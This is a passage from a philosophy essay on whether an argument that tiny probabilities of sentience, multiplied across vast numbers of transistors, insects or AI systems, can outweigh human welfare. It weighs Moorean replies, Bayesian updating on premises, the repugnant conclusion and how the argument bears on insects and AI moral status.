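To test the premises by themselves, suppose we knew that any sentient transistor would be in constant pain, and that a switch would end the pain in all 1.3 × 10^22 transistors made up to 2018. If the probability that transistors are sentient is one in a million, and a sentient transistor's welfare counts for a millionth of a person's, flipping the switch would be worth as much as the welfare of 13 billion people. The premises therefore imply that we should flip it even if doing so would kill a billion people, although there is a 999,999 in a million chance that no transistor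 is sentient and those people would die for nothing.

Someone who is sure of the premises can accept this result (modus ponens), while someone who is surer that flipping the switch would be wrong can conclude that at least one premise is false (modus tollens). Both inferences are valid, so we cannot use logic to choose between them.

The Christian philosopher Keith Ward said that if he thought people were just complicated physical mechanisms, he would respect them no more than atoms. He does respect people, so he denies that they are just mechanisms. In *Is there suffering in fundamental physics*, on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik writes that "Ward's modus tollens is my modus ponens." He accepts that people and atoms differ only in complexity, and concludes that atoms deserve a tiny amount of concern.

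### Reasoning from what we know better

The philosopher G. E. Moore defended the second kind of inference against sceptics about knowledge. *A Moorean defense of the omnivore?* (McPherson 2014) gives a typical sceptical argument. Suppose scientists kept your brain alive in a vat and stimulated it so that all your evidence seemed the same as it does now. You don't know that this isn't happening, and therefore you don't know that you have hands. Each step is hard to fault, but a follower of Moore replies that she is more certain that she has hands than that all the steps are true. She concludes that one of them is false, even if she can't say which.

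McPherson uses an everyday example to show that rejecting an argument without finding its mistake need not be a refusal to think. Four friends separately calculate an equal share of a restaurant bill. Three get $18.62 and the fourth gets $16.27. You can reasonably believe the three without finding the fourth friend's mistake. But your evidence for the common-sense claim has to be much stronger than your evidence for the argument against it. If it is only slightly stronger, you should suspend judgement.

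*Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism* (McPherson 2009) opens with Moore's question of how to decide which of two things it is more rational to be certain of. In his later paper, McPherson proposes five tests and concludes from them that meat-eaters can't answer arguments for vegetarianism in Moore's way. The last column of the table applies the same tests to the switch.

| Test | "I have hands" | "Eating meat is fine" | "People come before transistors" |
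|---|---|---|---|
| How confident are we? | Extremely | Often very, but less so | Extremely, in most cases |
| Do people outside philosophy agree? | Almost all | Most, but some are committed vegetarians | Almost all, though some traditions find mind throughout nature |
| How many other beliefs would have to change? | Nearly all | Few | Few about facts, many about what matters most |
| Does the challenge conflict with perception, ordinary inference or science? | Yes | No | No |
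| Can we explain the belief without supposing it is true? | Not easily | Yes, by habit and convenience | Partly |

On the last test, McPherson argues that people adjust their values to excuse what they and those close to them already do, as slave-owning families did. This explains people's confidence that eating meat is acceptable better than their confidence that transistors don't matter morally, because few people have needed to justify how they treat transistors. The critic of the swamping argument is therefore in a better position than the meat-eater, though a worse one than Moore.

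Philosophers also disagree about how well this kind of reply works in ethics generally. McPherson thinks it is less promising there than against Moore's targets. Fuqua (2021), in *Ethical Mooreanism*, argues that we have better reason to believe some moral claims than to believe the combined premises of any sceptical argument against them.

In John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, a person begins with judgements about cases, such as the switch, and general principles, such as maximising expected value. Where they conflict, she may revise either, depending on which she has less reason to trust, until they fit together. She gives less weight to a judgement that she can trace to prejudice. But two careful people who start with different levels of confidence may still disagree about whether to flip the switch.

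A related objection is that the argument "proves too much", meaning that the same reasoning would also establish things we know to be false. The wager on panpsychism is open to this objection because countless similar wagers each make a different remote possibility outweigh everything else, and they can't all be right. A defender of expected value can answer that the method requires adding up all the wagers, and that they contradict each other only when considered one at a time. This answer defends the principle, but nobody can list all the wagers, so it is hard to trust any result that someone draws from it.

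Moore's strategy can also support mistaken views. People once regarded racial and sexual inequality as common sense, and McPherson strongly suspects that they could not reasonably have kept that view once they understood the best arguments against it.

### The case for accepting the conclusion

Sebo thinks utilitarians should accept in principle that vast numbers of microbes could take priority over people. He argues that every moral theory has some implications that seem implausible, and that moral theory is supposed to improve our thinking rather than confirm it. He names four biases that would make us resist the conclusion even if it were true: self-interest, speciesism, a preference for the status quo, and scope insensitivity (the failure to care more as the number affected grows).

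These biases explain some of the reaction to the switch. No one can picture 10^22 of anything, and anyone would prefer a morality that ranks people like them highest. But most people would also deny that a single thermostat has any claim on them, and scope insensitivity can't explain that, because no large number is involved. Speciesism doesn't explain why someone who cares about dogs and would care about friendly aliens feels nothing for a circuit. The biases give us more reason to distrust our reaction to insects, since we might dismiss insects just because they are small and unlike us.

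Sebo also imagines a few enormous beings with far richer lives than ours, to whom eight billion humans would seem like a swarm of creatures with very little welfare each. We wouldn't accept their sense of absurdity as a reason to ignore us. This is a good reason not to dismiss small amounts of welfare, but it is a weaker reason to count transistors, because we are certain that we have welfare and not that they do.

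Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong raise the possibility that our moral intuitions are as unreliable here as intuitions about throwing rocks would be if we applied them to light crossing the edge of a black hole. In physics, though, experiments and observations can show that an intuition is wrong. The premises of the swamping argument also rest partly on moral intuitions, such as the thought that it is worse for two people to be in pain than one. If evolution and self-interest have distorted our moral sense, they may have distorted our judgement of the premises as well as the conclusion.

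Tomasik denies that he followed an argument against his own feelings. He agrees with his critics that morality should come from what one cares about deeply. He says he began to feel a slight sympathy for other physical systems once he came to see himself as one of them. When an online commenter said that utilitarianism leads to "silliness" such as concern for zooplankton, he answered that the thought of their suffering causes him real anguish.

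This is a fair reply to anyone who accuses him of accepting a conclusion he finds repellent. But he reports only a very weak feeling for physics, and physics outweighs people because of the multiplication. In the same essay at Reducing Suffering, he admits that he doesn't fully embrace that result emotionally, and that it feels cold compared with the suffering of animals. He also sometimes reasons like his critics, as when he agreed with Scott Aaronson that the supposedly conscious grid of logic gates pointed to a flaw in integrated information theory.

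Critics don't have to rely on the absurdity of the argument's conclusion. Vinding also distrusts common-sense intuitions about what suffering is, and he bases his case against suffering in particles on evidence about pain.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, who write about insects and AI systems rather than thermostats, argue only that if certain common principles about moral standing are correct, recent developments in animal science and computer engineering imply that humanity deserves much less priority than it gets. In a September 2025 draft, they took no stand on whether to accept that result or reject the principles. In the version published in April 2026, they say they are "of two minds". One is tempted to conclude that humanity does not deserve its usual priority, and the other is more inclined to replace or qualify the principles.

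They also criticise Sebo for combining radical principles with mild advice. They argue that if the interests of fish and insects vastly outweigh ours, Sebo is not fully frank in saying only that we should prioritise ourselves somewhat less. A reader who accepts the mild advice may not have noticed what the principles would require if circumstances changed.

### The dispute over the repugnant conclusion

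Philosophers have argued about a similar case since 1984, when Derek Parfit described what he called the repugnant conclusion. Sebo's version begins with a million people who have a million units of pleasure each. Two million people with 999,999 units each seem better, since each life is almost as good and there are twice as many of them. We can keep doubling the population and taking one unit from each person until everyone has a single unit. There are then more than 10^301,000 people, and the total pleasure is far greater than at the start. Yet many people refuse to believe that this population, whose members' lives are barely worth living, is better than the first.

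Some philosophers reject the principle that a world is better the more pleasure it contains in total. Others keep that principle but deny that we must always bring about the best world. Yew-Kwang Ng, whose article introduced Tomasik to panpsychism, does not find the conclusion repugnant. In 2021 a large group of philosophers and economists, including Ng and Sebo, published a joint statement that a theory is not inadequate merely because it implies the repugnant conclusion, though not all of the signatories accepted the conclusion itself.

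The history suggests that a reductio is unlikely to end a debate when every way of avoiding the conclusion has a serious drawback. But Parfit's case is about which people to create, and some philosophers avoid the repugnant conclusion by holding that we have no duty to create happy people. That reply does not help with the switch, because the transistors already exist. On the other hand, everyone in Parfit's vast population certainly has some welfare, whereas a transistor almost certainly has none, so someone can accept the repugnant conclusion and still refuse to flip the switch.

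### Finding the faulty premise

Even a successful reductio shows only that the premises are not all true. Suppose an argument has three independent premises, to which someone gives credences of 0.99, 0.9 and 0.6. The chance that all three are true is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.5346. She then becomes certain that the conclusion is false, and this tells her only that at least one premise is false. Her new credence in each premise is

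(old credence − 0.5346) ÷ (1 − 0.5346)

Her credences fall to about 0.98, 0.79 and 0.14. Her credence in the premise she already doubted falls the most, while her credence in the one she was nearly certain of barely changes. Someone who assigned the same three numbers to the premises in a different order could be just as sure that the conclusion is false but doubt a different premise most.

Sebo's doubts about our reaction affect how far it should lower these credences. Suppose she thinks she would be ten times as likely to find the conclusion absurd if it were false as if the premises were all true. The chance that they are all true then drops from 0.53 to about 0.10, and her credences in the individual premises drop to 0.98, 0.81 and 0.23. If she decides that bias would have produced the same reaction either way, her credences stay the same.

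If a critic still has a credence of 0.10 in the argument, multiplying the 13 billion people's worth of welfare by 0.10 gives 1.3 billion, which is more than the billion people the switch would kill. So unless she is certain that the argument is wrong, she can reject its conclusion only by refusing to apply expected value to the argument itself.

The table lists the steps that people could blame for the absurd conclusion. Ned Block, who is named there, warned that functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by what they do, tends to be either too strict, denying minds to beings that have them, or too liberal, granting minds to things that don't. Kammerer, also named there, continues a dispute with Leonard Dung in *Sentientism Still Under Threat* (2024) over whether consciousness has the moral importance that sentientists give it. His doubts come from physicalism rather than from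 how many electrons there are.

| Step | Who rejects or doubts it | Who defends it |
|---|---|---|
| Regularity | Hájek, Easwaran | Lewis, Skyrms |
| Expected value with no cutoff for small probabilities | Monton | Wilkinson |
| Addition of welfare, so that enough tiny amounts outweigh a large one | Supporters of lexical views | Sebo |
| Sentientism | Kammerer | Chalmers |
| Liberal theories of mind, on which very simple systems have mental states | Searle, Putnam, Block | Tomasik |

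Most of the people in the middle column had other reasons for their view. Hájek was thinking about infinitely fine darts, and Monton about gambles that would very probably leave us poor. These independent reasons make it more credible to reject a premise, because a critic who rejects one only to avoid concern for transistors hasn't explained why it is false. Rejecting sentientism may not avoid the conclusion anyway, because even if desires matter instead of feelings, someone with Tomasik's outlook will attribute a trace of desire to an electron.

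One way to locate the fault is to change one factor at a time and see when the conclusion stops seeming absurd. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Yayflies and Rebugnant Conclusions*, takes an example from a novel by Ned Beauman in which a scientist breeds insects that live for a few hours in intense joy. Suppose an insect farm produces a hundred million yayflies a day for what it costs to sustain one person. Each has a 0.1% chance of being sentient and, if it is, enjoys a millionth of the pleasure in a human lifetime. To keep the sums easy, Schwitzgebel rounds a human life up to 100,000 days. Over that time, the farm's expected value in human lifetimes of pleasure is

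10^8 × 10^5 × 10^-3 × 10^-6 = 10^4

The argument implies that the farm is worth ten thousand people, though Schwitzgebel gives the answer as a thousand, apparently by mistake. He invites readers who find this wrong to consider that classical utilitarianism may be mistaken. A commenter replied that rejecting utilitarianism isn't enough to avoid the conclusion, because it follows for anyone who thinks that pleasure is good for a being, that promoting welfare is important, and that more welfare is better.

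Now suppose the yayflies are certainly sentient, so the farm is worth ten million people. If preferring the farm still seems absurd, small probabilities aren't the problem. The mistake must be in adding up welfare or in measuring it by pleasure alone. But someone who would choose the farm if the insects were certainly happy, and objects only to choosing a far larger farm with a one-in-a-trillion chance of containing any happiness, should look for the mistake in the use of expected value.

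### Moral absurdity as evidence about consciousness

Rejecting a liberal theory of mind because it leads to an absurd moral conclusion means treating a moral judgement as evidence about which things are conscious. Steinebrunner gives a reductio of this kind in *The Ethical Implications of Radical Metaphysics of Consciousness*. If panpsychism and sentientism are both true, everything has moral status, which he thinks panpsychists can't accept. Taking panpsychism as given, he concludes that sentientism is false, but he leaves open whether the argument counts against sentientism or against panpsychism.

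Which view a person should give up depends on her initial credences. Suppose she gives panpsychism a credence of 0.05 and sentientism 0.8, treats them as independent, and then becomes certain that they aren't both true. Her credence in panpsychism falls to about 0.01, while her credence in sentientism barely changes. If she starts with 0.9 in panpsychism and 0.8 in sentientism, they fall to 0.64 and 0.29. Even the fivefold drop in the first case is far too small to stop atoms from morally outweighing people.

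There is also reason to doubt that either person should be certain. Most of us believe that electrons don't matter largely because we believe they feel nothing. If a demolition crew is confident that it is fine to knock down a house because they think it is empty, they can't use that confidence as evidence that nobody is inside. If we learned that electrons were in agony, we would stop thinking that they don't matter, so our present indifference is poor evidence that they aren't in agony.

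The argument is more promising against illusionism, the view that conscious experience doesn't exist but only seems to. Galen Strawson objected to Daniel Dennett's version that, if it were true, no one would ever have really suffered. The judgement that torture is terrible doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness, and hardly anything in ethics is more certain. Kammerer, who is himself an illusionist, considers in *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness* whether such consequences justify rejecting illusionism or only make us want to. He thinks they could support an argument against it if we had independent justification for our moral judgements. But if we know that pain is bad only by introspection, illusionism would also undermine that knowledge, because it implies that introspection misleads us.

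Illusionists can also keep the judgement about torture but explain it differently, for example by saying that victims desperately want the torture to stop. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong similarly argue that consciousness can't be sufficient for moral status if everything is conscious but some things lack that status, and can't be necessary for it if nothing is conscious but some things have it. In each case, we can keep both the moral judgement and the theory of consciousness if we give up a claim about why consciousness matters.

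One could instead reply to illusionists with a claim that isn't about morality. The philosopher Eric Sampson includes nihilism about consciousness among the views that people oppose with Moorean arguments. Someone with a toothache may be surer that it hurts than of any argument that nothing hurts, but nobody has that kind of certainty about whether an electron feels anything.

### What happens to insects and advanced AI systems

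If absurdity can defeat the argument for transistors, it might also defeat a more modest argument for concern about insects. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suppose that moral concern should be proportional to a being's capacity for pleasure and pain, and that insects have at least a millionth of our capacity. The world's 10^19 insects would then count for as much as 10^13 people, over a thousand times the number alive. In one of their examples, a runaway trolley will either destroy a colony of ten million ants or kill your neighbour. On these figures the ants count for as much as ten people, so you should save the ants.

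Many people will find this absurd as well. Whether their objection to transistors extends to insects depends on which premise they reject. Someone who rejects regularity or adopts a probability threshold can still give insects full weight, because the case for insects doesn't rely on tiny credences. So can someone who rejects liberal theories of mind, since insects have a brain structure that may function like our midbrain. But rejecting the addition of small amounts removes the enormous totals for insects too, and rejecting sentientism removes the usual reason for caring about them.

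Moderate concern for insects is easier to defend than the claim that they take priority over people. To conclude that we should avoid hurting insects for no good reason, we need only think that they may well be sentient and that pointless cruelty to creatures that may well be sentient is wrong. This argument doesn't require adding up the interests of many insects or weighing them against people's, so someone certain that ten million ants never outweigh a neighbour can accept it.

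A critic might worry that the line between insects and thermostats only reflects what seems absurd today. Ideas about sentience have changed quickly. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that in the 1970s US doctors often operated on babies without anaesthesia, because many doubted that babies could feel pain, whereas many mainstream scientists now defend the view that insects are conscious. The doctors' doubts don't show that common sense is too strict, since presumably most parents never shared them. And the case for insects grew stronger because researchers studied their brains and behaviour, while no comparable discovery has strengthened the case for thermostats.

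The argument for the moral importance of advanced AI systems may not depend on large numbers. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong describe a common view that anything able to consciously deliberate about what to do at least as well as a human deserves at least equal rights. If AI systems gain that ability, even one would qualify. Humans could reply that some other trait puts them above everything else, but Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously convenient to place the highest moral threshold just below ourselves and deny that anything could cross a higher one. Someone who rejects the swamping argument because it multiplies tiny credences by vast numbers would need a different objection to this one. This argument doesn't support moral concern for transistors or thermostats, because they don't deliberate.
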